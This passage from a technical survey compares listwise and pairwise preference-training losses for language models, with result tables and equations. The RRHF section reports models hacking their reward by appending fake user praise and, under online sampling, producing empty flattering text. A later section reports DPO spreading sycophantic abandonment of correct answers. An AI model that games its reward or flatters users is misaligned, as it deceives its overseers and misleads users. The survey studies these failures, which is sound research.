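| A, C | 0.794 | 0.500 | 0.397 |
| B, C | 0.342 | 0.131 | 0.045 |

Each weight is how much DCG would change if the two completions swapped places. Swapping A and C would lower DCG from 1.163 to 0.766, so the weight on that pair is 0.397. The weights change during training because they depend on the model's current order. If the model ranked the list backwards, the weight on A and B would fall to 0.059 and the weight on B and C would rise to 0.126, since B and C would then hold the top two positions.

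The losses differ most in how they push the score of the middle completion. The next table shows the negative gradient of each loss with respect to the three scores, which gives the direction and strength of the push on each score. Only the proportions within a row matter.

| Loss | Push on A | Push on B | Push on C |
|---|---|---|---|
| All pairs, logistic | +0.93 | 0 | −0.93 |
| Plackett–Luce | +0.63 | +0.14 | −0.78 |
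| Softmax cross-entropy | +0.23 | 0.00 | −0.23 |
| LambdaLoss | +0.26 | −0.06 | −0.20 |

A loss over all pairs leaves B unchanged, because ranking it above C exactly offsets ranking it below A. Plackett–Luce raises B, while LambdaLoss lowers it because keeping B below A affects DCG more than keeping it above C.

### Seven losses on the same lists

Liu and colleagues tested these losses on T5-large (770 million parameters) in two tasks, summarizing Reddit posts (TL;DR) and producing helpful dialogue using an Anthropic dataset. They fine-tuned the model and had it write eight completions per prompt. An 11-billion-parameter T5 model trained on human preferences then compared the completions in pairs, and each completion's label was its average probability of winning. Every loss used the same lists, and the pairwise losses used all the pairs. The table shows win rates against the reference text,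 as judged first by the model that made the labels (the proxy) and then by PaLM 2, a Google model not used in training.

| Loss | TL;DR, proxy | TL;DR, PaLM 2 | Dialogue, proxy | Dialogue, PaLM 2 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Pointwise squared error | 49.4% | 39.9% | 57.6% | 22.0% |
| Pointwise cross-entropy | 64.1% | 49.3% | 71.4% | 25.7% |
| Softmax cross-entropy | 75.4% | 58.6% | 73.2% | 28.9% |
| Pairwise hinge | 87.2% | 67.2% | 89.7% | 42.1% |
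| Pairwise logistic (DPO) | 88.5% | 67.1% | 91.1% | 44.8% |
| Plackett–Luce | 88.3% | 67.1% | 90.6% | 43.3% |
| LambdaLoss | 90.6% | 68.3% | 92.6% | 47.9% |

The pointwise losses did worst. Squared error is flawed here because the labels lie between 0 and 1, so even the worst completion has a target score of at least zero, which means a probability no lower than the reference model's. Softmax cross-entropy also did poorly. It suits lists with a few clear winners, such as clicks on search results, but eight plausible completions have labels averaging about 0.5, so their target shares are fairly even and the loss separates them only weakly.

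The proxy results overstate how well the training worked, because the same model labelled the lists, selected each run's checkpoint and gave the final score. That model agreed with human preferences on only 73% of held-out summary pairs and 70% of dialogue pairs. When PaLM 2 judged the outputs, LambdaLoss led both pairwise logistic and Plackett–Luce by 1.2 points on summaries, with overlapping confidence intervals. It led more clearly on dialogue, by 3.1 and 4.7 points respectively.

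Human raters saw a larger difference on summaries. When they chose the best of three, a majority picked LambdaLoss in 40% of cases, pairwise logistic in 19% and Plackett–Luce in 16%, with no clear preference in the rest. Their average scores on a five-point quality scale were closer, at 3.80, 3.63 and 3.67. The raters compared the three summaries directly, whereas PaLM 2 compared each with the reference, so a small difference in quality could decide more of the raters' choices. On dialogue, a majority picked the three methods in 27%, 20% and 20% of cases, respectively.

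LambdaLoss's advantage was smaller with a larger model. When the trained model also had 11 billion parameters, raters chose LambdaLoss summaries 27% of the time, against 25% for pairwise logistic and 19% for Plackett–Luce. These results are stronger evidence for LambdaLoss over Plackett–Luce than for listwise losses over pairwise ones, because the pairwise losses also used the full lists.

One argument for LambdaLoss is that it uses the size of quality differences. A loss that uses only the order treats a list labeled 0.99, 0.50 and 0.01 the same as one labeled 0.51, 0.50 and 0.49, but LambdaLoss gives the pairs in the first list 42 to 58 times as much weight. Human rankings usually don't record the size of the differences. Liu and colleagues also trained on OpenAssistant, a dataset in which people ranked three completions per prompt, and gave every list the same evenly spaced labels. With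 PaLM 2 as the judge, LambdaLoss had a win rate of 27.1%, pairwise logistic 25.5% and Plackett–Luce 23.5%. The test had only 155 prompts, so LambdaLoss's lead over pairwise logistic amounts to two or three prompts.

### More completions or a better loss

Song, Yu and colleagues (2023) introduced an earlier method, PRO, in *Preference Ranking Optimization for Human Alignment* and attributed much of its success to longer rankings. They objected that pairwise training never compares the best completion with all the others at once. PRO applies the Plackett–Luce loss to the average log-probability per token and adds a likelihood term for the best completion. It also scales each comparison by the gap in reward-model score, so near-ties count for little.

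They trained LLaMA-7B on Anthropic's dialogue pairs, then extended each pair to a list of three with an answer from Alpaca, a small instruction-tuned model, or from ChatGPT. One reward model ranked the lists and a different one scored the results:

| Method | Original pairs | Plus an Alpaca answer | Plus a ChatGPT answer |
|---|---|---|---|
| SFT on the best completion | 48.8 | 57.7 | 63.8 |
| DPO | 52.8 | 59.3 | 64.1 |
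| PRO | 55.4 | 58.7 | 68.0 |

With only two completions, Plackett–Luce is an ordinary pairwise loss, so PRO's lead on the original pairs must come from the average score, the likelihood term or the scaling rather than from ranking lists. Adding ChatGPT's answers raised SFT's score by 15 points without any ranking loss, so better text accounts for most of the improvement in the last column. Ranking the completions below the best one contributed little. When Song and colleagues kept only the first stage, which compares the best completion with the rest, the score fell by 0.6 points with Alpaca's answers and 0.2 with ChatGPT's.

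The likelihood term and the scaling kept the model from collapsing. Removing both lowered the reward on the Alpaca lists from 58.7 to 32.3 and BLEU from 22.1 to 2.1. Removing only the likelihood term lowered BLEU to 18.3 but slightly raised the reward.

Zhao, Wang and Yin (2024), in *Ordinal Preference Optimization*, separated the effect of the loss from the effect of the extra completions. They ranked eight completions per prompt with a reward model and trained Mistral 7B on the same lists in several ways. Their loss maximises a smooth approximation of NDCG, which is DCG divided by its highest possible value. The table gives win rates against the SFT model, both on AlpacaEval and averaged over four tests.

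| Use of the eight completions | AlpacaEval | Average |
|---|---|---|
| Best and worst only | 74.8% | 67.4% |
| Best against each of the others | 86.7% | 79.2% |
| All pairs, logistic | 82.8% | 78.3% |
| All pairs, hinge | 83.3% | 79.3% |
| All pairs, LambdaLoss weights | 86.1% | 80.7% |
| Plackett–Luce | 83.5% | 79.4% |
| Smoothed NDCG | 87.5% | 80.9% |

Using the list in any of these ways instead of a single pair added 11 to 13 points on average, and the choice among them changed the result by less than 3 points. Comparing the best completion with the others worked about as well as comparing all pairs, so variety among the rejected completions seems to matter more than their order. The benefit was less consistent on a model with 500 million parameters, where all-pairs logistic and Plackett–Luce did slightly worse on AlpacaEval than the single pair.

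NDCG changes only when two completions swap places, so it is flat almost everywhere and gives no gradient to train on. Zhao, Wang and Yin therefore used a differentiable approximation, but the trained model got worse as they made the approximation more exact. Replacing the exponential gain with the plain label made little difference.

### Ranking only the top

A full ranking includes distinctions among mediocre completions, which judges may find hard to make. Tang and Feng (2025), in *Beyond Pairwise*, therefore train on partial rankings, such as the best two of five in order. Their framework, ranked choice preference optimization (RCPO), accepts any model of choice with a tractable likelihood. The Plackett–Luce version stops after the first k stages. The other version uses a Mallows model, in which the chance of choosing a completion depends only on how many others rank above it:

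$$P(y \mid S) = \frac{\phi^{\,d(y,S)}}{1+\phi+\dots+\phi^{|S|-1}}$$

S is the list, d(y, S) is the number of completions ranked above y, and φ, between 0 and 1, measures how scattered the choices are. With φ = 0.5 and three completions, the chances of choosing the first-, second- and third-ranked completions are 57%, 29% and 14%, however much they differ in quality.

For training, Tang and Feng replace the count d with a sum of sigmoid functions of score differences. If the preferred completion's score is 4 below its rival's, the logistic loss gives the pair a weight of 0.98, while the resulting Mallows loss gives it 0.02 before scaling for φ. A wrong label that strongly contradicts the model therefore does little damage, but a correct label that does so also does little to correct the model's ordering.

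They sampled five completions per prompt from Llama 3 8B Instruct, ranked them with a reward model and compared several treatments. Arena-Hard is a test of 500 technical prompts. GPT-4.1-mini judged the responses on both tests.

| Training signal | AlpacaEval 2, length-controlled | AlpacaEval 2, raw | Arena-Hard | Training hours |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| DPO, best and worst | 41.2% | 40.2% | 32.6% | 1.5 |
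| DPO, all pairs implied by the top two | 33.0% | 38.5% | 29.6% | 11.5 |
| Mallows, best and worst | 39.3% | 48.7% | 36.5% | 1.5 |
| Plackett–Luce, top two | 40.1% | 47.7% | 35.8% | 3.5 |
| Mallows, top two | 42.0% | 53.0% | 37.2% | 3.5 |

Changing the loss on a single pair from DPO to Mallows raised the raw win rate by 8.5 points, and using a list instead of a pair added another 4.3. On Arena-Hard, the same two changes added 3.9 and 0.7 points. Most of the improvement over DPO therefore came from changing the loss on a single pair. Plackett–Luce beat DPO by 7.5 points in raw win rate but trailed it by about 1 point after correction for length, so longer answers may explain much of its gain. When GPT-5-mini judged Arena-Hard instead, DPO scored 25.9%, Mallows with one pair 27.4% and Mallows with the top two 25.8%, so the list had no measurable benefit on that test.

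The length-controlled win rate rose from 39.2% at k = 1 to 42.0% at k = 2, then fell to 41.1% at k = 3 and 39.9% at k = 4, so ranking more places did not steadily improve it.

The poor result for DPO on all pairs conflicts with the Mistral results, where training on all pairs clearly beat training on one. The training procedure may explain the difference. Ranking the top two of five completions implies seven pairs, and Tang and Feng report nearly eight times the training time, which suggests that they trained on each pair as a separate example and took many more steps on the same completions. The other experiments combined a list's pairs in one loss. The Llama model had also already gone through its developers' preference training, while the Mistral model had gone only through SFT.

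### Wrong rankings and ties

Longer lists give a judge more chances to make mistakes. Wu, Qian and colleagues (2026), in *Distributionally Robust Listwise Preference Optimization*, guard against this by mixing the loss for the observed ranking with the loss for the worst possible one:

$$\mathcal{L}_{\text{robust}} = (1-\rho)\,\mathcal{L}_{\text{PL}}(\text{observed}) + \rho\,\max_{\sigma}\mathcal{L}_{\text{PL}}(\sigma)$$

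A list of eight has 40,320 rankings σ, but the worst is always the reverse of the model's own ranking, so sorting by score finds it. For scores of 0.2, 0.1 and 0, the order C, B, A has a loss of 1.946. With ρ = 0.1, the robust loss is 0.9 × 1.646 + 0.1 × 1.946, or 1.676. The added term grows as the scores spread apart, which discourages the model from assigning too much probability to any one ranking.

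In one experiment, an 8-billion-parameter Qwen3 model was trained on ranked lists of four completions, with some of the training rankings deliberately corrupted. Agreement between the model's rankings and clean ones was measured with Kendall's τ, the share of pairs in the right order minus the share in the wrong order.

| Training rankings | DPO | Plackett–Luce | Robust, ρ = 0.05 |
|---|---|---|---|
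| Clean | 0.316 | 0.362 | 0.347 |
| Closest neighbours swapped in every list | 0.281 | 0.322 | 0.327 |
| Worse completion moved to the top in 40% of lists | 0.302 | 0.321 | 0.329 |
| Worse completion moved to the top in every list | 0.039 | 0.103 | 0.146 |

Training with the robust loss gives slightly lower accuracy than plain Plackett–Luce on clean data, and clearly higher accuracy only under extreme corruption. The robust loss is also sensitive to ρ, and at ρ = 0.10 it did worse than plain Plackett–Luce in all four rows.

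In a second experiment, the model generated new completions during training and a reward model ranked them. Without the robust term, the 8-billion-parameter model's win rate against the dataset's preferred completions, as judged by GPT-4, fell from 25.0% with two completions to 23.8% with four. With the robust term at ρ = 0.05, it rose from 27.7% to 28.9%. The robust term thus raised the win rate more than the two additional completions did.

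Ties cause a different problem, because a strict ranking has to put one of two equally good completions first. Suppose A and B are both correct solutions and C is wrong, but the data list them as A, B, C. At the scores above, Plackett–Luce pushes A up more than four times as strongly as B. Liu, Sun and colleagues (2026), in *Beyond Pairs*, replace the list with a graph of layers. Completions of equal quality share a layer, and each completion competes only with those in worse layers:

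$$\ell_i = -s_i + \log\Big(e^{s_i} + \sum_{j \text{ worse than } i} e^{s_j}\Big)$$

Their method, GraphDPO, averages this loss over all completions that are ranked above at least one other. In the example, A and B are each compared only with C, and the loss pushes on them nearly equally. The same approach handles completions that can't be ranked against each other, such as two programs that pass the same number of tests but not the same tests.

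They trained 4-billion-parameter Qwen3 models with eight fresh completions per prompt and tested them on school mathematics (GSM8K), competition mathematics (MATH-500) and programming (APPS):

| Loss | GSM8K | MATH-500 | APPS |
|---|---|---|---|
| DPO, best and worst | 87.1% | 82.7% | 68.4% |
| Plackett–Luce (PRO) | 88.8% | 82.3% | 68.8% |
| LambdaLoss (LiPO) | 89.7% | 85.4% | 69.0% |
| GraphDPO | 92.4% | 87.4% | 72.9% |

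Adding a verified solution as the top item raised GraphDPO's scores further, to 92.8%, 88.9% and 73.8%. On the mathematics tasks, answers are either right or wrong, so the graph has only two layers and the loss compares each correct answer with all the incorrect ones. Even on APPS, where completions are layered by the share of tests they pass, only 17.8% of prompts produced three or more layers before training. The gains therefore depend little on graphs with many layers. GraphDPO doesn't impose a false order on tied completions, which probably explains much of its lead over Plackett–Luce. This explains less of its lead over LambdaLoss, whose formula also skips tied pairs. On GSM8K, accuracy rose from 88.8% with two completions to 92.0% with four, but only to 92.4% with eight.

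### Preferred and rejected roles

Haldar, Xing and Song (2026), in *Divergence based Ranked Preference Alignment for LLMs*, treat preference training as separating the distribution of preferred completions from that of rejected ones. Earlier losses of this type worked only with pairs. In a longer list, a middle completion belongs to both groups, since it beats some completions and loses to others. Their method, f-RPO, counts each completion partly as preferred and partly as rejected. Higher-ranked completions get more weight as preferred, and comparisons between completions further apart in rank get more weight.

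For three completions, A has a weight of 2/3 as a winner. B has 1/3 as a winner and 2/9 as a loser, for a net 1/9, and C has 7/9 as a loser. In the version based on total variation distance, the loss for a single list is

$$\tfrac{1}{2}\Big[-\tfrac{2}{3}\,\sigma(s_A) - \tfrac{1}{9}\,\sigma(s_B) + \tfrac{7}{9}\,\sigma(s_C)\Big]$$

Unlike Plackett–Luce, this loss depends on each score separately and changes when all scores shift together.

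With the same number of training steps, the smallest model's rank correlation with the target order was 0.100 for DPO, 0.113 for Plackett–Luce, 0.149 for total variation and 0.165 for a version based on reverse KL divergence. Changing the loss had a larger effect than moving from pairs to rankings. In generated text, the total variation version won 81% of comparisons with the untrained 1.5-billion-parameter Qwen model, against 57% for Plackett–Luce and 59% for the Mallows loss. On Llama 8B, the win rates were 55%, 49% and 51%. Haldar and colleagues kept only rankings with clear gaps between neighbouring reward scores, so the results do not show how f-RPO handles the near-ties that make real lists unreliable.

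### When a list is worth its cost

How much extra labelling a list needs depends on who or what ranks the completions. A reward model that scores completions one at a time needs eight scores to rank eight completions, the same number it needs to find the best and worst of them. Training on the whole list then adds only computing time, such as the 3.5 hours instead of 1.5 in the Llama experiment. A few more completions are therefore worth trying, particularly when a program can check the answers and the labels are reliable. A judge that compares two completions at a time has more work to do, since comparing every pair in a list of eight takes 28 judgements, although sorting algorithms need fewer.

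Human raters have to read every completion, and much of what a full ranking adds concerns the middle of the list. A strict ranking of eight completions can carry up to 15.3 bits of information, compared with 1 bit for a pair, but ordering the weaker completions brought little or no benefit in the experiments with PRO, Mistral and Llama. It therefore seems more sensible to ask raters for the best one or two of three to five completions than for a complete order. This is an extrapolation, since reward models ranked nearly all of the lists in these experiments. The experiments also mostly added completions to a fixed set of prompts, so they do not show whether raters' time would be better spent on single pairs from new prompts.

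## The ranked data these losses need, and what they add to fine-tuning

SFT needs only the preferred completion from each preference pair, so the rejected completions that a ranking loss also needs are worth collecting only if they improve the model further. To test this, researchers train one copy of a model on the preferred completions and another on the full pairs.

### What the rejected completion adds

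Zhao, Joshi and colleagues (*SLiC-HF*, 2023) made this comparison on Reddit TL;DR, starting from a 770-million-parameter T5 model they had fine-tuned on human-written summaries. They used 64,000 human judgements on pairs of summaries from other models to train a ranking model and a reward model, each with 11 billion parameters. The ranking model reads two summaries and predicts which one people would prefer, while the reward model scores one summary at a time.

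To get pairs from the model's own text, they sampled eight summaries per post and ran a knockout tournament with the ranking model as referee. Its seven matches give seven preference pairs and one winner. SLiC-HF then trains with a hinge loss on the pairs, plus a likelihood term on either the human-written summary or the best sample. The ranking model also judged the results:

| Training after the first SFT | Words per summary | Win rate over human-written summaries |
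|---|---|---|
| None | 24 | 45.0% |
| SFT on the preferred completions in the human-labelled pairs | 31 | 51.7% |
| SFT on the best of 8 samples | 28 | 65.4% |
| SLiC-HF on the human-labelled pairs | 41 | 82.9% |
| SLiC-HF on samples, pairs labelled by the reward model | 38–39 | 82.4–83.5% |
| SLiC-HF on samples, pairs labelled by the ranking model | 38 | 85.5–86.2% |

SFT on the best of eight samples scored 65.4%, while SLiC-HF with its likelihood term on that same sample scored 85.5%. This is the cleanest comparison because both methods raise the probability of the best sample, but only SLiC-HF also lowers the probability of the others, which adds 20 points. On the human-labelled pairs, using the rejected summaries adds 31 points. Model size matters less here, since an 11-billion-parameter model with SFT alone reached only 62.3%.

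These win rates probably exaggerate the benefit, because the judge had also labelled some of the training pairs. The models trained on reward-model labels still won more than 82% of comparisons, so the judge's labels cannot account for most of the gain. But the reward model and the judge were trained on the same human judgements, so they may share biases. The summaries also grew from 24 words to about 38, which would raise the win rates if the judge favours longer summaries, even if the summaries were no better otherwise.

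Human raters confirmed the direction of the result. They compared four summaries for each of 100 posts and picked SLiC-HF's as the best 73% of the time, the human-written one 13%, and those from SFT and from further SFT on the best samples 5% each. They also judged 96.6% of SLiC-HF's summaries factual, the highest share of the four, against 94.9% for SFT. SLiC-HF still had the higher quality scores when Zhao and colleagues compared summaries of similar length.

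The comparison with RLHF is closer. Raters preferred SLiC-HF to OpenAI's 6-billion-parameter RLHF summariser from 2020 in 66% of cases when the ranking model had labelled the pairs, and in 56% when the reward model had. The 56% result was not statistically significant, and the lead is no larger than the one SLiC-HF started with, because its SFT model had already beaten OpenAI's SFT model 56% to 44%. SLiC-HF's summaries were also 4 to 5 words longer than the RLHF model's, and at equal length the two were about equally good. This is a good result for a much smaller model and a simpler method, but it doesn't show that ranking beats reinforcement learning.

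### Learning to match the best of several samples

Yuan, Yuan and colleagues (2023), in *RRHF*, used a similar recipe for dialogue. Each completion's score s is its average log-probability per token. The loss adds a hinge without a margin, over all pairs in a list, to ordinary likelihood on the completion y* with the highest reward r:

$$\mathcal{L}_{\mathrm{RRHF}} = \sum_{r_i < r_j} \max(0,\; s_i - s_j) \;-\; \log \pi_\theta(y^{*}\mid x)$$

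For the completions A, B and C from the first section, the hinge terms add up to 1.5 and the likelihood term on A adds 6.

RRHF trained Alpaca, a 7-billion-parameter instruction-following model, on prompts from Anthropic's dialogue dataset. For each prompt, a reward model ranked four completions from Alpaca and the two that came with the dataset. The same reward model scored the trained models. Alpaca's average reward was −1.18 before training, −1.14 after training without the ranking term and −1.03 with it, so about three quarters of the gain came from ranking. PPO, with the same reward model, also reached −1.03. In 100 comparisons, human annotators preferred RRHF's answer 27 times and PPO's 25 times, and called the other 48 ties.

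The trained model's reward came close to the average reward of the best completion in each training list:

| Completions in each list | Best in the list, on average | Model after training |
|---|---|---|
| Two from the dataset | −1.28 | −1.31 |
| Four from Alpaca | −1.02 | −1.08 |
| All six | −0.95 | −1.02 |
| All six, second round with new samples | −0.77 | −0.96 |
| All six, third round with new samples | −0.65 | −0.94 |

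Yuan and colleagues conclude that RRHF learns from best-of-n sampling, in which a system generates n answers and keeps the one with the highest reward. The trained model gets most of that benefit from a single answer, so users no longer need to generate n. The gap between the two grows from 0.07 to 0.29 in later rounds. By then the models had begun to exploit the reward by writing an imaginary user's praise after their answers. The researchers cut this text off in the test but not in the training lists, which inflates the middle column.

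Online sampling, which draws new completions from the current model throughout training, made reward hacking much worse. The average reward rose to 0.34, far above anything in the table, while the answers became friendly but empty text that thanked the user and offered more help. Perplexity, measured with a separate small model, rose from about 14 to 64. Adding a KL penalty fixed this, and the reward of −0.86 was still better than that of PPO or any offline run. With offline samples, the model can only learn to prefer the best text that already exists, which limits both its improvement and its ability to exploit the reward model.

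### Pairs of weak completions

In the first row of that table, training on the dataset's own pairs lowered Alpaca's reward from −1.18 to −1.31. The reward model scored the preferred completions lower than what Alpaca already wrote, and RRHF's likelihood term trains Alpaca to produce them. A model trained without that term might still learn from the difference between the two completions.

Geng, Ivison and colleagues (2025) tested this idea in *The Delta Learning Hypothesis*. They took UltraFeedback and removed every completion generated by a model about as good as Llama 3.2 3B or better. They trained Llama models with either SFT on the preferred completions or DPO on the pairs. In another experiment, they used Llama 3.1 8B's own answers as the preferred completions and the 3B model's answers as the rejected ones.

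*Olmo 3* (2025), a report on a family of fully open models, has the same comparison for long reasoning. Qwen3 32B wrote the preferred completions and Qwen3 0.6B, a model about a fiftieth of its size, wrote the rejected ones. The scores below are averages over eight benchmarks for Llama and ten for Olmo:

| Model and source of the pairs | Before | SFT on preferred | DPO on pairs |
|---|---|---|---|
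| Llama 3.2 3B, weak UltraFeedback | 57.8 | 54.0 | 59.0 |
| Llama 3.1 8B, weak UltraFeedback | 63.9 | 56.1 | 64.5 |
| Llama 3.1 8B, own answers over the 3B model's | 63.9 | 62.7 | 64.3 |
| Olmo 3 7B, Qwen3 32B over 0.6B | 70.3 | 64.5 | 72.9 |

In every row, SFT on the preferred text made the model worse and DPO on the pairs made it better. The DPO gains for Llama are small, at 0.4 to 1.2 points. Reversing the labels in the third row lowered the average to 63.2, so whether DPO helps depends on which completion it favours.

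The Olmo result differs from the others because Qwen3 32B scores 83.2 on these benchmarks, well above the model in training. *Olmo 3* attributes the damage from SFT to the model's earlier fine-tuning on even better reasoning text, which left it little to gain from imitating Qwen3. DPO raised scores the most in competition mathematics and programming, but lowered the instruction-following score from 79.7 to 75.2.

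In a toy experiment, DPO pushed a model far beyond its training data. Llama 3.2 3B originally used an average of 5.9 bold section headings per answer. After SFT on answers with three headings, it used 4.4. After DPO on pairs that preferred three headings to two, it used 81.1, turning almost every word into a heading. DPO on pairs in which both answers had three headings barely changed the original average. The model had learned from the three-versus-two pairs that more headings are better, but the pairs gave no upper limit.

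Geng and colleagues then applied the idea to Tülu 3, an open 8-billion-parameter model. Its developers had built its preference data from the answers of much larger models, with GPT-4o as the judge. Geng and colleagues replaced that data with pairs in which Qwen 2.5 3B wrote the preferred answer and Qwen 2.5 1.5B wrote the rejected one, and used no judge. The average score on 11 benchmarks rose from 57.2 after SFT to 63.4, compared with 63.0 for the original preference data. Labels based on model size matched GPT-4o's preferences on 80.5% of pairs, and training on the same pairs with GPT-4o's labels gave an average of 62.9.

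About a third of this gain comes from AlpacaEval 2, where the score rose from 12.2 to 36.1. Calling the preferred completions weak is also an overstatement. Qwen 2.5 3B, which wrote them, matches the Tülu SFT model on average but scores 63.1 against 31.2 on the MATH benchmark, so the Tülu model could have learned some mathematics by imitating its answers. Results on GSM8K, a benchmark of school mathematics, give cleaner evidence. Qwen 2.5 1.5B solves 66.2% of the problems, and DPO with its answers as the preferred ones raised the Tülu model from 76.0% to 79.8%.

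### Why a difference can teach more than an example

Geng and colleagues prove a version of their hypothesis for logistic regression with two labels. Each model is a direction in a high-dimensional space, and its accuracy depends only on α, the cosine of the angle between that direction and the true one. An α of 0.8 gives about 80% accuracy, 0.5 gives 67%, and 0.3 gives 60%.

Suppose a student at 0.8 learns from two teachers at 0.5 and 0.3, with the stronger teacher's label always preferred. Where the teachers agree, the two halves of the loss cancel and the student learns nothing. Where they disagree, exactly one of them is right, and more often it is the stronger one. So the remaining signal points toward the truth on average, although both teachers are worse than the student. The student improves, given enough dimensions and a suitable training length, if

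$$(\alpha_c-\alpha_r)(1-\alpha_0^2) \;>\; \alpha_0\,\langle e_0,\; e_c-e_r\rangle$$

The subscripts 0, c and r stand for the student, the stronger teacher and the weaker teacher, and e is a model's error, the part of its direction unrelated to the truth. The left side is 0.2 × 0.36 = 0.072. The right side is large only if the difference between the teachers' errors resembles the student's error, and unrelated errors are nearly perpendicular in a high-dimensional space. The left side shrinks as the student improves, to about 0.02 for a student at 0.95, so weak teachers help a strong student less. Training for too long also makes the student copy the teachers' errors.

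The proof covers a much simpler setting than a language model, but it makes the hypothesis plausible. It also suggests when the hypothesis should fail, for example when the two teachers' errors differ systematically in a direction the student already leans toward.

### When the gap helps and what else it carries

Geng and colleagues trained the Tülu model on completions from all 21 pairings of seven Qwen 2.5 models and measured the average quality gap in each dataset on a five-point scale, using GPT-4o. Results improved as the gap grew to about 0.55 points, then levelled off. The quality of the preferred completions mattered much less once it matched that of the model in training. DPO on preferred answers from the 3B model, paired with the best rejected completions, helped more than SFT on answers from the 72B model. But the Tülu model had already had SFT on strong data, which probably reduced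 the benefit of more SFT.

Training with DPO on two of the 21 datasets made the model worse. Both datasets paired answers from Qwen 2.5 72B with answers from a smaller model (32B or 14B), so the chosen and rejected answers were close in quality. Because the rejected answers were much better than the trained model's own, DPO lowered the probability of good text.

*Instruction Quality Matters* (2026) argues for smaller gaps, because a model soon learns to separate very different completions and the logistic weight on those pairs falls toward zero. That argument is compatible with the plateau at 0.55. Every pair starts with the same weight under DPO, so the model can learn a lot from pairs with a wide gap early in training and little from them after that.

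*Decomposing the Delta* (2026) points out that the gap between two models differs from the gap within each pair of their responses, which can vary enormously. *From "Weak" Signals to Strong Models* (2026) indicates how noisy such pairs are. Across seven pairings of a larger and a smaller model, only about a fifth of the prompts were answered correctly by exactly one of the two. On those prompts, the larger model was correct 84% to 89% of the time for search tasks, but only about 66% for reasoning. In one case, response pairs from search models with 7 billion and 3 billion parameters failed to improve a stronger student.

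Some failures come from the training setup instead of the data. The *Instella-MoE Technical Report* (2026) says that DPO on reasoning pairs reused from Olmo 3 at first left the model less accurate than SFT had. Instella-MoE is a mixture-of-experts model, which sends each token to a few of many subnetworks and has extra mechanisms to spread the tokens evenly. Those mechanisms suited the much higher learning rates of earlier stages. With them switched off, DPO improved response quality and preserved reasoning.

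Preference pairs that contrast two models' responses also transfer unintended differences between the models. Blank, Ying and colleagues (2026), in *Sycophantic Agreement Transfers with Neutral Data via Contrastive Preference Optimization*, measured how often a model that has answered a factual question correctly switches to a wrong answer when the user objects. For the instruction-following version of Olmo 3 7B, this rate rose from 12% after SFT to 32% after DPO. About half of the preference data paired responses from Qwen3 32B with responses from Qwen3 0.6B, and the larger model switches 22.5 times as often as the smaller one. Training on those pairs alone gave a rate of 35%, compared with 0.6% when the labels were reversed.

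Filtering the data would not easily prevent this. Only 11 examples in the dataset involved a user correcting a fact, and none showed the model wrongly giving in. Blank and colleagues trained 15 models on pairs from different sources, and the log ratio of the two source models' rates explained 76% of the variance in the trained model's rate. Six other preference losses raised the rate at least as much as DPO did, while SFT on the preferred completions caused less than half of the increase. Pairs that GPT-4.1 chose from a pool of 23 models also caused less than half of the increase, perhaps because a varied pool has fewer consistent differences between the preferred and rejected sides. Using one model for each side removes the need for a judge, but training then reinforces every habit that distinguishes the preferred model from the rejected one.

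### Other models' completions and the model's own

On-policy data come from the model being trained. *What Matters in Data for DPO?* (2025) also counts data from a recent checkpoint of that model. Most pairs in the delta learning experiments were off-policy, meaning they came from other models. DPO can use either kind because its loss depends only on the completions' log-probabilities, not on where the completions came from.

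SLiC-HF gave an early sign that it matters which model wrote the ranked texts. When Zhao and colleagues trained directly on human-labelled pairs written by other models, the loss fell as expected but the summaries kept getting longer. They suspect this happened because the texts were unlike what the model itself would write. Training on the model's own ranked samples converged reliably. The 82.9% win rate for the direct version came from a checkpoint that the ranking model had picked before the summaries became too long. Even without a ranking loss, SFT on the best of the model's own samples beat SFT on the preferred summaries from other models by 14 points, though selecting the best of eight also gave it better targets.

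In *Preference Fine-Tuning of LLMs Should Leverage Suboptimal, On-Policy Data*, Tajwar, Singh and colleagues (2024) used artificial preferences about length to study when fresh samples help. In one task, shorter completions were always better, so the starting model rarely wrote the best ones. In another, the best length was 203, the average in the data, so the model already wrote good completions often.

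In the task where the best completions were rare, PPO learned faster and reached better results with fresher samples, and DPO had a large advantage over SFT on the preferred completions. DPO on newly sampled pairs did best there, ahead of both offline DPO and PPO. In the task where the best completions were common, freshness made almost no difference to PPO, and DPO had no advantage over SFT. Rejected completions and fresh samples therefore seem to help in the same situations, and their benefits seem to add up. The best completions are rare in many real tasks, because people tend to prefer answers much longer than the ones an SFT model writes.

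Tajwar and colleagues explain both benefits by the direction of the KL divergence that each method minimises. Suppose an ideal model would write two good completions with probability 0.49 each and a bad one with probability 0.02. The table compares two imperfect models, one spread evenly and one committed to a single good completion:

| Model's probabilities (good, good, bad) | KL from the ideal to the model | KL from the model to the ideal |
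|---|---|---|
| 0.33, 0.33, 0.33 | 0.32 | 0.68 |
| 0.96, 0.02, 0.02 | 1.24 | 0.58 |

Likelihood training on good completions minimises the first kind of divergence, which favours the even spread because it is large when a model gives any good completion too little probability. The evenly spread model writes the bad completion a third of the time. Reinforcement learning on the model's own samples minimises the second kind, which favours the committed model. Tajwar and colleagues also show that lowering the probability of rejected completions tends to move probability to the completions that were already most likely, so offline DPO also favours the committed model somewhat. The drawback is that the committed model almost never writes one of the two good completions.

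### Online and offline training with the same loss

RLHF trains online, on completions the model generates during training, while DPO as first published trains offline, on fixed pairs. But the two also use different losses. Tang, Guo and colleagues (2024), in *Understanding the performance gap between online and offline alignment algorithms*, removed this difference by using the IPO loss for both online and offline training.

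The researchers first trained an 11-billion-parameter preference model to stand in for human judgement and used it to relabel four public datasets. They trained the offline method directly on those labels. For the online method, they trained a smaller preference model on the same labels and used it to judge the new completions, so neither method had extra information about the true preferences. At a given KL divergence from the SFT model, online training generally had the higher win rate, and its peak win rate was higher on all four datasets. The researchers tuned settings only for the offline method, so the tuning did not favour online training.

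They then tested several explanations for the gap:

| Possible explanation | Test | Result |
|---|---|---|
| Online training sees more varied completions | Offline training on everything the online run had generated, in random order | Little improvement on three of four datasets |
| The offline completions are too poor | Offline training on pairs from the finished online model | Only slightly better than SFT |
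| The fault lies in losses that compare completions | SFT on the better of two completions, online and offline | Gap remained on two of three datasets |
| The models are too small | Models with 3 and 11 billion parameters instead of 770 million | Gap narrowed slowly |

The exception in the first and third rows was data from Chatbot Arena, a website where users vote between two models' answers. Tang and colleagues also found that a model's skill at telling preferred completions from rejected ones did not predict how well it wrote.

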